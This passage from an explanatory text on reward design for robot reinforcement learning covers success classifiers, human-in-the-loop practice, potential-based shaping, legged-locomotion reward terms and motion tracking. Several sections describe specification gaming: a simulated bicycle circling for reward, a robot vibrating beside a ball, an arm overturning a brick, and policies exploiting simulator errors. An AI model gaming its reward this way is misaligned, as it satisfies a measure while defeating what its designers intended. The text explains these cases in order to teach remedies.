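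Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose negative examples came from a random policy. In one simulated task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. With the fixed classifier, the robot finished 2.71 or 3.93 metres from the goal on average, depending on how the reward combined the classifier's outputs over time. With VICE, it finished about 0.6 metres away in both cases. In a task where an arm pushed a cylinder, the average final distance was 0.25 with the fixed classifier and about 0.1 with VICE.

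VICE also did better on these two tasks than training with the true reward, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's graded output, which can reward partial progress. In a simple maze, though, the true reward worked better. All of these tests were simulations with only five runs per method.

VICE also includes successful attempts among the negative examples. So once the policy reaches the goal as often as the positive examples show it, the classifier can no longer tell positive from negative examples at the goal, and an ordinary classifier's output there would approach one half. The classifier can still give a low score to situations that appear only in the policy's attempts.

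*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) adds occasional human labels instead of assuming that every attempt is a negative example. The robot selects some of the situations it has visited, and a person labels each as a success or a failure. The person doesn't need to anticipate every kind of failure, and can correct the classifier when it mislabels a situation the policy has reached.

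### Practice with a person ready to take over

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines a success classifier with human help during practice. It builds on an earlier system, SERL, which used demonstrations but no corrections. The researchers tested HIL-SERL on tasks such as inserting computer parts, assembling an IKEA shelf and fitting a timing belt around pulleys.

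For each task, a person steers the robot for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. Classifiers trained on these images were usually more than 95% accurate, compared with 83% for always predicting failure. The classifier for inserting a memory card reached 97%, but it checks up to 100 steps per attempt. If it made independent mistakes on 3% of failure images, about 95% of failed 100-step attempts would include a false reward. This calculation is not exact because successive images are so alike, but it shows why Luo and colleagues collected extra examples when they found false positives.

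Next, the person records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot begins to practise. Whenever it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the person can take over with a 3D mouse. The system keeps one collection of demonstrations and another of the robot's own experience. It adds the corrections to both and draws equally from each at every training step. Corrections become rarer and shorter as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because the value function then overestimates how well the robot is doing.

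Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, but the timing belt took 6. The final policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each task, and in all 10 attempts to assemble the entire shelf. A hundred successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

Luo and colleagues compared most of these policies with HG-DAgger, the variant of DAgger that imitates a person's takeovers. They gave HG-DAgger the same number of attempts and a similar amount of human help. For two fast tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, they used plain behaviour cloning instead. The imitation policies averaged 49.7% success, ranging from 2% on the timing belt to 95% on clipping a cable into place.

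HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6 for imitation. The discount on later rewards helps explain this. In the memory card task, the discount factor was 0.97 per step, at ten steps a second. Finishing in 4.8 seconds, as HIL-SERL did, rather than 8.3, the average for imitation, makes the final reward worth about 2.9 times as much at the start. Imitation has no comparable reward for finishing faster than the person demonstrating the task.

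Three tasks were used to test the system with parts removed. Without demonstrations or human corrections in training, the robot never succeeded at any of them. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it flipped the object every time, inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never assembled the car dashboard. Human corrections were therefore essential for some tasks but not all.

HIL-SERL's results are much narrower than QT-Opt's. Each HIL-SERL policy handles one task with particular parts, whereas QT-Opt picked up objects it wasn't trained on.

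By 2026, researchers were using HIL-SERL as a baseline for newer methods. *ReF-HIL* (2026) includes it in a comparison on five real tasks. The ReF-HIL method also starts with 20 demonstrations and adds corrections during practice, but it changes how the value function learns about actions close to those the person chose. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists ConRFT and HAPO among the systems that use human-guided reinforcement learning to fine-tune VLAs. It objects that such systems use reinforcement learning for the whole task instead of separating its stages, and that they do not explicitly address changes in what the cameras see.

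### What failed attempts contribute

A successful grasp shows that one action worked, but not how far the gripper could have moved before it missed. Failed attempts help locate that boundary, especially if they looked promising beforehand. Pinto and Gupta found that about 2,000 attempts chosen by their trained network improved its predictions more than another 20,000 random attempts did. Many random failures are easy to predict, whereas failures of grasps the network chose show where its predictions are wrong.

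Similarly, QT-Opt's last 28,000 attempts, which the policy made as it trained, raised success on new objects from 87% to 96%. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that these attempts quickly corrected overoptimistic predictions.

Failures are most useful when they include a variety of actions. In simulation, Kalashnikov and colleagues compared data from a scripted policy with data from a partly trained one. Both policies succeeded about 30% of the time, but the script nearly always moved the gripper down and then up, while the trained policy tried more varied movements. With 300,000 recorded steps, training on the scripted data gave 20% success, training on the varied data gave 37%, and training on an equal mixture of the same total size gave 86%. The mixture combined direct routes to success from the scripted data with examples of what happened after other actions from the varied data.

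HIL-SERL also uses failures that imitation would discard. When a person takes over from the robot, HG-DAgger learns from the person's actions but not from the robot's moves just before the takeover. HIL-SERL uses those moves to train its value function, which can learn that they led to trouble.

Failures are useful only if they are labelled reasonably accurately. Kalashnikov and colleagues examined the 28 apparent failures in QT-Opt's final test and found that three were successes. The photographs used to check the grasps had probably missed small objects. A few such errors evidently did not prevent learning, but if the check consistently misses small objects, the robot gets no reward for picking them up.

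Timing can also affect the label. QT-Opt sometimes lifted a toy octopus by a tentacle and ended the attempt, but the toy then slipped out as the arm continued upward. The system recorded a failure, although the last image the policy received showed a successful grasp. Kalashnikov and colleagues note that requiring a higher lift before the attempt could end would have given the policy more reliable feedback.

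## A simulated bicycle that rode in circles, and rewards for partial progress

A robot that learns only from a success label needs some successes before it can learn anything. Random grasping succeeded often enough by chance, while HIL-SERL needed demonstrations and human corrections. Engineers can also reward partial progress, which makes a sparse reward dense. This often speeds up learning, but it can also change what the robot learns.

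### How long luck takes

Suppose a robot chooses among three actions at each step and earns a reward of 1 only if it gets 20 steps in a row right. If it chooses at random, each attempt succeeds with probability (1/3)²⁰, or about one in 3.5 billion. At ten actions a second, an attempt lasts two seconds, so the first reward takes about 220 years on average. Each additional step in the sequence roughly triples that time.

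Most of the difficulty comes from requiring one exact action at every step. If any two of the three actions would work at each step, the chance of success rises to (2/3)²⁰, or about one in 3,300, and the wait falls to just under two hours. Rewarding every correct step helps even more, because a learner that keeps each correct action it finds needs about three tries per step, or 60 in all. Real learners don't progress this neatly, but the contrast between 60 tries and 3.5 billion is the main argument for dense rewards.

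The learner also has to find the reward more than once. If it updates each value only from the value one step later, the first success changes its estimate for the last action alone, and the estimate for the first action changes only after about 20 successes. *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (2021) describes both problems in a simulated task with a reward of 1,000 at the goal. On average the learner did not receive the reward, so it rarely explored beyond the goal. Even when it reached the goal, the reward could have almost no effect on the values near the start. Adding intermediate rewards improved performance significantly on a 5 × 5 grid.

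Researchers call such additions reward shaping. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to animal training, where a trainer rewards steps toward a trick before the animal can perform the whole trick.

### Balancing first, then finding the goal

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a controller to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. They used the Sarsa(λ) algorithm, which, like QT-Opt, learns to predict the return after each action. Its training target, however, uses the action the controller takes next instead of the best one available. It also corrects its predictions for recent actions as well as the latest one, so a fall can immediately lower the predicted return for the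 steering that led up to it. The corrections are smaller for older actions, and the number λ sets how quickly they shrink.

Randløv and Alstrøm counted balancing as learned once the bicycle stayed upright for 1,000 seconds. None of the first 151 rides covered more than 7 metres.

The goal lay 1,000 metres from the start. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), the 1998 system used one neural network to keep the bicycle upright and another to steer it toward the goal. A beginner that wobbles about at random has practically no chance of riding a kilometre to a particular spot, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding toward it. At first they did not penalise riding away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles near the start, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. (Retellings often shrink the circles, and *Examples of AI's behaving badly* calls them "tiny".)

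A simplified example shows why circling was rewarded. Suppose the bicycle receives a reward of 1 for every metre it moves closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. On a circle with a 5-metre radius, the nearest point is 10 metres closer to the goal than the farthest point. Each lap therefore adds 10 to the total reward, and the bicycle can keep circling indefinitely.

| Ride | Metres lost cost nothing | Metres lost cost 1 each |
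|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, 1,000 m away | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One lap of the circle | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 laps | 10,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 laps, then to the goal | 11,000 | 1,000 |

The reward per metre is the same for a circle of any size. A lap of radius r is 2πr metres long and yields a reward of 2r, which is 1/π, or about 0.32, per metre. Riding straight to the goal yields 1 per metre, over three times as much, but the reward stops when the bicycle arrives.

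The discount on future rewards determines whether circling or riding straight is worth more. If a reward loses 0.01% of its value for each metre ridden before the controller receives it, endless circling is worth over three times as much as the straight ride, leaving aside any reward for reaching the goal. If it loses 0.1% per metre, the straight ride is worth about twice as much as circling. Even then, a learner could settle on circling, because a steady turn is stable and a controller that has only just learned to balance risks a fall whenever it tries something else.

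The direct fix is to subtract as much reward for each metre lost as is given for each metre gained, as in the last column of the table, so that the total reward for every lap is exactly zero.

A football-playing robot had a similar fault. Its designers, David Andre and Astro Teller, rewarded it for touching the ball because possession matters in football. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Here too, an equal penalty each time it lost contact would have cancelled the reward.

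### Rewards that cancel around every loop

Both repairs give each situation a score and pay only for changes in that score. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer chooses any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every situation. When the robot moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

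F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal in metres.

The proof consists of adding up these extra rewards over an attempt that passes through situations s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The reward at step t counts γᵗ times as much as one at the start, so the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. Only the two ends survive:

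γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the attempt continues indefinitely, γ is below 1 and Φ stays within bounds, the first term shrinks to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return from that start changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. The same argument works from any later situation, so the advantages of actions do not change either.

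With no discount (γ = 1), F for the bicycle is simply the number of metres gained or lost, and the circle earns 10 − 10 = 0 per lap. With a discount, the rewards look stranger. A bicycle that stays 1,000 metres from the goal with γ = 0.99 receives

0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10

at every step, apparently for doing nothing. But the discounted sum of 10 per step for ever is 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000. A bicycle that rides to the goal, where Φ is zero, also collects exactly 1,000 in extra rewards over the whole trip. The shaping gives neither an edge, and the ordinary reward for arriving decides between them.

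Ng and colleagues also showed that if an extra reward is not a difference in potential, there is some task in which it makes a worse policy look best. Suppose two routes join the same two places, and rewards are not discounted. The ordinary reward is 10 along the first route and 9 along the second. If the extra reward adds 3 to the first and 5 to the second, the totals are 13 and 14, and the robot learns to take the worse route. A difference in potential would have added the same amount to both. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known faults in shaping to extra rewards that are not differences in potential.

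The condition applies when a designer wants a guarantee without knowing how the robot's world responds to its actions. In a particular task, other additions to the reward can be harmless. For example, a bonus given only for actions that the best policy already takes leaves that policy the best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. However, to check that a bonus goes only to the right actions, the designer must already know which actions are right, and that is what training is meant to find out.

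### Choosing a potential

Any bounded potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but some potentials speed up learning much more than others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using the negative of the distance to the target object for a robot arm, and the negative of the number of grid steps to the goal for a maze. Ng and colleagues also give a method for building potentials from subgoals, so that the robot receives a reward for each stage it completes.

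The ideal potential would be the value function of the best policy. The shaped reward for a step would then be

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which is the formula for the advantage of an action. In a task without randomness, the best action in each situation would earn 0 and every worse one would earn less. The robot could choose correctly by looking one step ahead, without waiting for the end of the attempt. Nobody has this function before training, so a practical potential is a guess at it.

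Under the theorem, no choice of Φ changes the best policy, although Ibrahim and colleagues write that the designer should choose Φ carefully to avoid changing it. Care is still worthwhile because a bad guess can slow learning.

Suppose the goal is 100 metres ahead of the bicycle, behind a canal whose near bank is 80 metres away, and the only bridge is 300 metres along the bank. Riding straight to the water earns 80. Riding to the bridge first loses about 200, because the bridge is about 300 metres from the goal, and the ride from there to the goal then earns about 300. Crossing is still the best policy, but the early rewards favour riding to the water. For a learner that keeps its values in a table, shaping has the same effect as adding each situation's potential to its initial value. Here, distance to the goal gives misleading initial estimates, which the learner has to correct through experience.

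*RECREG* (2026) reports such a case, in which learners must obey safety rules that a small state machine checks during each attempt. Two potential-based shaping schemes gave different results. One, which generated its rewards automatically from the state machine, made learning slightly less stable, and the algorithm settled on a suboptimal policy. The other, based on cycles in the state machine, made learning more stable and led to an optimal policy. The theorem covers which policy is best under the shaped reward, but it does not guarantee that a particular algorithm will find it.

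### What happens when an attempt ends

The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero if the ride never ends. In practice, each attempt ends when the bicycle falls, reaches its destination or runs out of time, and the term can then differ between attempts.

Suppose the only ordinary reward is 1 for reaching the goal, there is no discount, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal in kilometres. On a gentle detour, the bicycle reaches the goal 60% of the time and otherwise falls at the start. On a rough direct track, it reaches the goal 50% of the time and otherwise falls 50 metres short. The detour is better, with an average ordinary reward of 0.6 against 0.5.

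Shaping adds 1 to the reward for reaching the goal, 0 for a fall at the start and 0.95 for a fall near the goal. The average reward becomes 1.2 for the detour and 1.475 for the track, so the robot learns to take the track, the worse route, because falls there happen near the goal.

The remedy is to set the potential to zero whenever an attempt ends, for any reason. Every attempt then collects the same extra reward of 1 in total, and the detour scores higher, by 1.6 to 1.5. A bicycle that falls at the start receives a final reward of 1, while one that falls near the goal receives only 0.05, because the final reward brings every attempt up to the same total. An engineer who mistook this for an error and removed it would reintroduce the fault.

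### When the original reward is wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that policy is not what the designer wants.

*CycleRL* (2026) ran into this problem while training a controller for a real bicycle. The reward includes a constant term for each time step that the bicycle stays up, and others for matching a target speed and heading. If the term for staying up dominated, the controller could learn to stand still, so the speed and heading terms have more weight. Adding a potential would not have helped, because if standing still maximizes the original reward, it also maximizes the shaped one.

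In a better-known example, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to put a red brick on top of a blue one. According to DeepMind (2020), the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, which is high when the brick sits on another. The arm turned the red brick over instead. This raised the bottom face one brick's height above the table, so the arm got the reward without the harder task of picking the brick up and placing it on the blue one.

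A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Specification gaming* corrects the article's description of the reward. The arm received a fixed reward for grasping if the brick's bottom face was more than 3 cm up, regardless of how much higher it was. If the reward had grown with height, lifting the brick well clear of the table would have earned more than overturning it. With a fixed reward, both earned the same amount, and overturning was easier.

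The comment also calls this a shaping reward, meant to guide the arm towards stacking. Suppose it gave 0.25 at every step for 100 steps, an invented figure. An arm that overturned the brick at once and then did nothing would receive a total of 25. If the designers had instead assigned a potential of 0.25 to states with the bottom face raised, the arm would have gained 0.25 once and lost it at the end of the attempt. Overturning the brick would then have added nothing to the total, and a separate reward for a finished stack would have determined the best policy.

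If the height of the bottom face had been the only reward, no potential could have helped. The designers would have had to change what they measured, for instance by also checking that the brick was the right way up. The height was a good sign of lifting as long as the brick stayed upright, but the controller learned to turn it over.

### Tasks that no per-step reward can express

For some tasks, unlike the examples so far, the designer could not have written a better reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard definition of a reward as a function R(s, a), which depends on the present situation and the action taken. The reward can't depend on what the robot did earlier unless the description of the situation includes it.

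In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, David Abel and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a reward of this kind can express. They considered three ways for a designer to specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the trajectories a robot might follow. For each, they proved that some tasks have no matching reward function.

A delivery robot shows how this can happen. It travels back and forth through two corridors, A and B, and people can get used to it keeping left or keeping right, as long as it does the same in both. The designer would therefore accept left–left and right–right equally, and wants both to earn more than left–right and right–left. Let A_L be the reward for keeping left in corridor A, and so on. Without a discount, a round trip under the two acceptable policies earns

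A_L + B_L and A_R + B_R

while the two unacceptable ones earn

A_L + B_R and A_R + B_L

The two acceptable policies together earn A_L + A_R + B_L + B_R, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the designer picks. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies all the rewards in corridor B by the same factor.

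One reply is that the designer can usually accept a reward that favours only one of the acceptable policies. For example, a reward of 1 for keeping left makes left–left the best policy, and the robot behaves acceptably. Right–right then counts as a failure, although the designer would have been just as happy with it. This could matter if keeping left turned out to be much harder to learn.

Another reply is to give the robot a memory. If the description of the situation includes the side it took in the last corridor, a reward of 1 for taking the same side again expresses the task exactly. Reward machines, which *RECREG* discusses, are small state machines that track what has happened so far, and the reward can depend on their state. *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* also extends the description of the situation so that rewards can depend on the robot's history. The designer still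 has to know which part of the past matters, and every extra thing to remember multiplies the number of situations the robot has to learn about.

Critics of single-number rewards propose a larger change. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a dispute over the "Reward is Enough" hypothesis, which holds that maximising one number could give rise to abilities such as language and social intelligence. A response called "Scalar Reward is Not Enough" recommends several numbers at once, each for a different aspect of the task. For the delivery robot, one number could count left passes in corridor A and another those in corridor B. Of the four policies, the acceptable ones make the two counts match. A weighted sum of the counts would bring back the original problem, because it is again a single reward for each step. The designer has to compare the totals after the trips, using a rule that does more than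 add them up.

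## Walking robots and the many-term reward function

The bicycle's reward had only a few terms. Engineers who train walking robots often add together ten or twenty, because a command such as "walk forward at half a metre per second" specifies little about how the robot should move. A robot can follow this command while dragging its feet or slamming its joints into their stops.

### Why legged robots learn in simulation

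A quadruped typically has 12 motors that each need a new instruction 50 times a second, and nobody can say what all those instructions should be. But it is easy to check whether the robot moves at the commanded speed, so walking suits learning from rewards.

Most legged robots learn in simulation because the usual drawbacks of practising on a real machine are especially severe for them. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues write in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019) that complex skills typically take weeks or months of continuous trial and error, and that a half-trained controller can make sudden, chaotic movements. One exception is the quadruped in *A Walk in the Park* (2022), which learned to walk in the real world in about 20 minutes.

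Hwangbo and colleagues worked with ANYmal, a quadruped the size of a medium dog. Engineers usually spent months tuning a controller by hand for each new robot, or even for each new manoeuvre. ANYmal was also hard to simulate, because its motors drive the joints through springs and nobody had an accurate formula for the resulting forces. The researchers therefore recorded the real robot's commands and joint torques, and trained a network to predict the torques from the commands. This was supervised learning, and the labels came from the robot's own sensors. With the network in place, the simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time, and each training session took at most 11 hours on one personal computer.

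The trained policy was transferred directly to the real robot. In a test with random speed commands, its average error was 0.143 m/s, against 0.231 m/s for the best existing controller, and it used less torque and power. It also broke ANYmal's speed record by 25%. The robot trotted, although nothing in the training specified a gait. With a different reward, the same method produced a policy that got the robot back on its feet after a fall.

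In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) cut the training time to under 4 minutes for flat ground and 20 minutes for uneven ground by simulating thousands of ANYmals at once on a single graphics processor. With 4,000 robots, 1,500 policy updates and about half a second of walking per robot between updates, the training adds up to roughly 35 days of experience.

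The robots started on easy terrain. A robot that walked off the edge of its 8-metre square moved to a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the commanded distance moved back to an easier one. Step heights on the stairs increased with difficulty, from 5 to 20 cm. Each attempt ended after 20 seconds, even if the robot was walking well. Treating this like a fall would have made the value function underestimate the future rewards from good walking, so the program added the predicted future return whenever time ran out.

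### A reward with nineteen terms

The ANYmal reward of Rudin and colleagues had nine terms. A longer example comes from Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, who trained a Unitree Go1, a small commercial quadruped, with five rewards and 14 penalties. At each step, the program multiplies each term by its weight and adds up the results. These are 12 of the 19:

| Term | What it measures | Weight | Behaviour it discourages |
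|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed | Closeness to the command | +5 | Ignoring the command |
| Turning speed | Closeness to the command | +5 | Drifting off course |
| Foot air time | Time in the air beyond 0.175 seconds | +5 | Short, shuffling steps |
| Foot clearance | Closeness to a height of 8 cm | +5 | Dragging the feet |
| Gait | Feet landing in the right pattern | +10 | An irregular gait |
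| Action smoothness | Change since the last command | −1.5 | Jerky movement |
| Joint torque | Effort of the motors | −0.0005 | Wasted effort |
| Joint deviation | Distance from the normal standing pose | −0.75 | Odd postures |
| Trunk orientation | Tilt | −5 | Leaning |
| Foot force | Force on each foot, squared | −0.00002 | Hard footfalls |
| Joint position limit | Joints at or past their limits | −100 | Hitting the stops |
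| Calf contact | Calves touching the ground | −1 | Scraping along |

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz used several terms to correct faults in earlier training runs. The robot's calves scraped the ground when it walked backward, so they added penalties for calf and thigh contact. Earlier policies also hit the joint limits for a single step at a time. Such a brief violation reduces the total reward only slightly unless the penalty has a large weight, so they set the weight to −100. They gave the air time and clearance terms large weights to make sure the feet left the ground, and penalised foot force to protect the hardware.

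Other terms reflect taste. Rudin and colleagues rewarded longer steps because they look better.

The weights are a poor measure of each term's importance because the terms have different units. The weight for foot force is only 0.00002, but it multiplies the square of the force. A landing force of 200 newtons therefore reduces the reward by 40,000 × 0.00002 = 0.8, which is 16% of the maximum reward for matching the commanded speed. A landing at 60 newtons reduces it by only 0.07.

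Some penalties also apply to good walking. If each of the 12 joints is 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from its standing position, the deviation term subtracts 12 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 1.8 from the reward at each step. A robot cannot walk without bending its legs, so the other terms have to outweigh this penalty.

### When standing still pays best

A common formula for the speed reward is

exp(−error²/0.25)

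where the error is the difference between the commanded and actual speeds in metres per second. A robot that follows the command exactly earns 1. If the command is 0.5 m/s and the robot stands still, the squared error is 0.25, so it earns exp(−1), or about 0.37.

A robot that stands still incurs almost no penalty for torque or jerky motion. Before penalties, walking perfectly earns 0.63 more per step than standing. If the penalties for walking come to 0.7 per step, walking earns 0.30 in total and standing earns about 0.37, so standing becomes the best policy.

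Even with lower penalties, a robot can fail to learn to walk. Suppose a skilled walk would incur a penalty of 0.2 per step and get a net reward of 0.80. Early in training, the robot stumbles along at 0.2 m/s, which gets 0.70 for speed, but its jerky movements incur a penalty of 0.4. Its net reward is 0.30, less than it would get for standing. Training then makes the robot move less often, and it may never practise enough to find the skilled walk.

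The strength of this effect depends on the command:

| Commanded speed | Speed reward for standing still | Extra speed reward for moving at 0.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 1 m/s | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At a target speed of 1 m/s, a robot earns almost no reward for standing still, but it also earns almost none for a slow first step. Replacing 0.25 in the formula with a smaller number has a similar effect at lower target speeds, reducing the reward for standing still and also for the robot's first clumsy steps.

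The shaping theorem does not rule out this fault, because penalties for torque and jerkiness are not differences in potential. Engineers add these penalties to change which policy is best, but it is hard to change it only as much as intended.

If the penalties outweigh the rewards in total, falling over can become the best policy. A robot that loses 0.1 per step loses 100 over 1,000 steps, but only 1 if it falls after ten steps and the attempt ends. A small reward for every step the robot stays up can prevent this, though it also rewards standing still.

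### Setting the weights and raising the penalties

One remedy is to start with small penalties and increase them during training. With the penalties at a tenth of their final size, the beginner in the example earns 0.70 − 0.04 = 0.66 for stumbling forward, well above the 0.37 for standing. By the time the penalties reach full size, it may walk smoothly enough that walking still earns more than standing.

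Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, tried to avoid fine-tuning the reward weights. They used the same reward to train a newer ANYmal and a two-legged robot, the LimX TRON1. They set each penalty's weight to a power of ten, chosen so that the penalty would contribute 10 to 100 times less than the task rewards.

The robots had to reach a goal rather than hold a speed. A robot can earn up to 100 for being at the goal throughout the last four seconds of an attempt, and up to 50 for facing the right way in the last two. These rewards leave the robot free to choose how to get there. To help it find the goal, the program also gives it 5 per second for moving roughly toward it. The bicycle learned to circle under a similar reward, but here the robot receives the same 5 per second once it is near the goal, so it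 gains nothing by circling instead of arriving.

Zhang and colleagues discouraged standing still by ending the attempt. If the robot is more than a metre from the goal and has moved less than half a metre in the last five seconds, it receives a penalty of 10 and starts again. Slipping, stumbling and similar faults each carry a penalty of only 1 per second, so the robot can make some of them while it learns.

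### Exploiting the simulator

A policy can also earn rewards through movements that work only in the simulator, because reinforcement learning can exploit errors in the simulated physics. DeepMind's article on specification gaming mentions a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Such a movement can earn a high reward even if the reward function is a good measure of walking on a real floor.

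Zhang and colleagues penalise states where they expect the simulation to become unrealistic. The penalties start when a joint exceeds 95% of its position limit, 90% of its speed limit or 80% of its torque limit.

Another approach is to vary the simulator's physics, so that a policy cannot rely on one set of errors. Suppose a fast gait earns a reward of 10 on floors with a friction coefficient of at least 0.8, but slips and earns 0 on floors with less friction. A cautious gait earns 8 on any floor. If the simulator keeps friction fixed at 1, training favours the fast gait, which would fail on a real floor with friction of 0.6. If the simulator instead draws friction evenly from 0.5 to 1.25, the fast gait works 60% of the time and averages 6, so training favours the cautious one.

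Rudin and colleagues used this same range of friction. They also added noise to the sensor readings and pushed each robot every 10 seconds, changing its velocity by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz varied the masses of the robot's parts as well. After policies trained without a model of the Go1's motors had transferred poorly, they trained a network to model the motors, as Hwangbo and colleagues had done for ANYmal. The real Go1 then recovered from three increasingly hard kicks, stumbling but never falling completely.

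Randomisation can make a robot more cautious than it needs to be. In the friction example, this caution loses the robot 2 points on a floor with good grip. Hwangbo and colleagues make the same point, and note that engineers usually combine randomisation with a more accurate simulator. Randomisation also covers only what the engineers think to vary. If the simulator computes collisions wrongly in every version of its world, a policy can exploit that error in all of them.

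### Humanoid walking with fewer than ten terms

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, report that rewards for humanoid robots often have more than 20 terms, which makes them hard to tune. They used fewer than ten for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1:

- rewards for matching the commanded speed and turning rate;
- a reward for moving the feet at the right height;
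- a reward for every step without a fall;
- penalties for extreme joint positions, a tilted torso and abrupt changes in the commands;
- penalties for feet that cross or don't point the same way.

All the penalties grow during training as the robots learn to stay up longer. Seo and colleagues also set the commanded speed to zero 20% of the time, so that the robots would learn to stand still at that command instead of walking on the spot.

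Training took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, in a simulator with rough ground, pushes, delays, and randomised masses and friction. The researchers compared two algorithms, FastSAC and FastTD3, with PPO, the usual choice for this kind of work. PPO collects new experience for each round of updates and then discards it. FastSAC and FastTD3 can reuse old experience because they learn a Q-function, as QT-Opt did for grasping. Both learned to follow speed commands much faster than PPO, which struggled when the simulator pushed the robots every one to three seconds.

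Seo and colleagues also found that averaging two value predictions worked better for their robots than using the lower of the two, as QT-Opt did to guard against overestimates.

The experiments show that a short reward can be enough for walking on real humanoids. The 15-minute result doesn't show that a short reward is faster to learn from than a long one, because the experiments compared algorithms, not rewards. Even with fewer reward terms, the engineers still had to choose how much to randomise, when to end an attempt and how quickly to raise the penalties. They also encouraged a symmetric gait by adding mirrored experience to the training data, which can partly take the place of a reward term.

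Some walking robots still take much longer than minutes to train. Zhang and colleagues needed about 60 days of processor time, split across eight graphics processors, to train ANYmal to climb and to cross gaps using a map of the terrain that it built as it moved.

### Tracking human motion

A written reward becomes unwieldy for a movement such as a dance or a roll, because what makes the movement look right is hard to put into formulas. Engineers can instead record a person and reward the robot for following the recording. The recording contains poses but not motor commands, so the robot can't learn from it by behaviour cloning and has to use reinforcement learning to find commands that reproduce the poses without a fall.

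Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniRetarget*, trained a Unitree G1 this way with five reward terms. One rewards the body for matching the position, orientation and velocity of the recorded motion, and another does the same for any object the robot is handling. The other three penalise abrupt commands, joints beyond their limits and collisions between parts of the robot. The team took the reward weights from an earlier system, BeyondMimic, without adjusting them. The real robot carried a 4.6 kg chair to a platform, used it as a step to climb up, jumped off and rolled to absorb the landing.

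Much of the design work shifted to preparing the recordings. A G1 is smaller than a person and has different proportions, so a program has to convert the person's poses into robot poses. A simple conversion that matches points on the body can leave the robot's feet sliding or its hands inside the box it is supposed to hold. Engineers often used to add reward terms for contact, slipping and air time to make up for such errors.

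Yang and colleagues corrected the poses instead. Their program connects points on the body, the object and the ground into a mesh, and finds robot poses that distort this mesh as little as possible. It also requires the feet to stay put when they bear weight, the joints to stay within their limits and solid bodies not to overlap. They then trained policies on recordings from their own converter and from three others, using the same reward settings for all of them:

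| Converter | Success when moving objects | Success on terrain such as platforms |
|---|---|---|
| OmniRetarget | 82% | 95% |
| PHC | 71% | 53% |
| GMR | 51% | 79% |
| VideoMimic | 4% | 52% |

Success here means staying close enough to the reference motion to avoid ending the simulated attempt. The success rate therefore measures how well a robot can follow each set of recordings, not how useful or natural the movement is. For movement without objects or terrain, policies reached 100% success with both OmniRetarget's recordings and a public set from Unitree, although the public set had more physical errors.

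The reward also needed an exception for one movement, a backflip off a wall. A human foot bends against the wall, but the G1's foot is rigid and has to meet the wall at a different angle. Yang and colleagues removed the reward for copying the foot's orientation and doubled how far the hands and feet could depart from the recording. The real robot then completed the flip in all five attempts.

### Rewards written by language models

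Another way to reduce the work is to have a language model write the reward function as code. *Eureka* (2023), by Ma, Liang and colleagues, introduced a loop for doing this:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and the simulator, and writes several candidate reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning program trains a policy with each one.
3. The system selects the best candidate by how well its policy does the task.
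4. The model reads statistics from that training run, including the value of each reward term over time, and writes a new set of candidates.

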